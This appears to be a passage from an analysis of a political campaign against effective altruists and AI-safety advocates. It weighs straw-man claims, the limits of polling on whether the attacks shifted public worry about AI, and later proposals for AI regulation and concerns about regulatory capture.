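| The White House memo: effective altruists put "shrimp over families" | Straw man | Wanting to help shrimp as well as people does not mean ranking shrimp higher. |
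| Johnston: the attackers often claim that AI is best left "unregulated, unmonitored, and unencumbered" | Straw man of some of them | By his own count, one of their main arguments is that liability law already applies. |

Some of these cases are hard to judge. Trump also made a substantive claim, that AI would not take over the world, though he gave no reason for it. The memo's line about "foreigners over citizens" is closer to the truth than the one about shrimp. Effective altruists count foreigners and citizens equally, and they often spend money abroad because it goes further in poor countries. A voter may object to that without misrepresenting their views. Johnston was describing what some accounts say, and a few of them may really want no rules at all.

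### Whether the attacks changed public concern

Forlini said in late September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited the Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Johnston cited the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that the salience of AI, or how much it is on people's minds, had risen more in a week than in the past year. The two polls measure different things, since someone can think about AI more often and fear it less.

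A single poll taken after the attacks cannot show whether opinion changed, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. Even two polls with the same question, one before the attacks and one after, would not show what caused a change, because Coxon's thread, weeks of news coverage and the company leaders' own warnings all arrived at about the same time as the campaign. Suppose that 50 percent of people were worried at the start of September, that the news alone would have raised this to 65 percent, and that the attacks persuaded 5 percent of the public to stop worrying. A pollster would find 60 percent and might report that the attacks had backfired, even though they had reduced worry.

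One way round this is to compare people who trust Trump with people who don't. Both groups saw the news, but his attacks should have persuaded mainly his supporters. The effect would then be roughly

(change among Republicans) − (change among Democrats)

If worry rose by 4 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, the 8-point difference would suggest that the attacks had held down worry among Republicans. But some Democrats may have become more worried because Trump told them not to be, which would also widen the gap. For a cleaner test, a pollster could show the Pentagon's post to a random half of respondents and then ask everyone the same questions about AI.

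Johnston thought the campaign was succeeding in many ways, because politicians and the White House had taken up its arguments. He and Forlini may both be right, since a campaign can win over officials while public opinion moves against it. Curi and Caputo note that concern about AI safety had become bipartisan, and the bills that Lieu and Obernolte introduced in July fit that description.

### October and November

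In October Wang accused effective altruists of organising a slowdown, and in November Williams accused them of being too close to the AI companies to stop those companies. Both charges could be true of different people, because the movement includes campaigners for regulation as well as employees and shareholders of Anthropic.

In November, Amodei published a second essay, proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. He opposed a general pause. Raji's 2023 objection to licences applies here too, since a law that a leading company helps to design may keep out smaller rivals. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to read the proposals closely. Whether they would protect Anthropic from competition depends on which companies the law would cover, what compliance would cost, and whether a new competitor could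 afford it.
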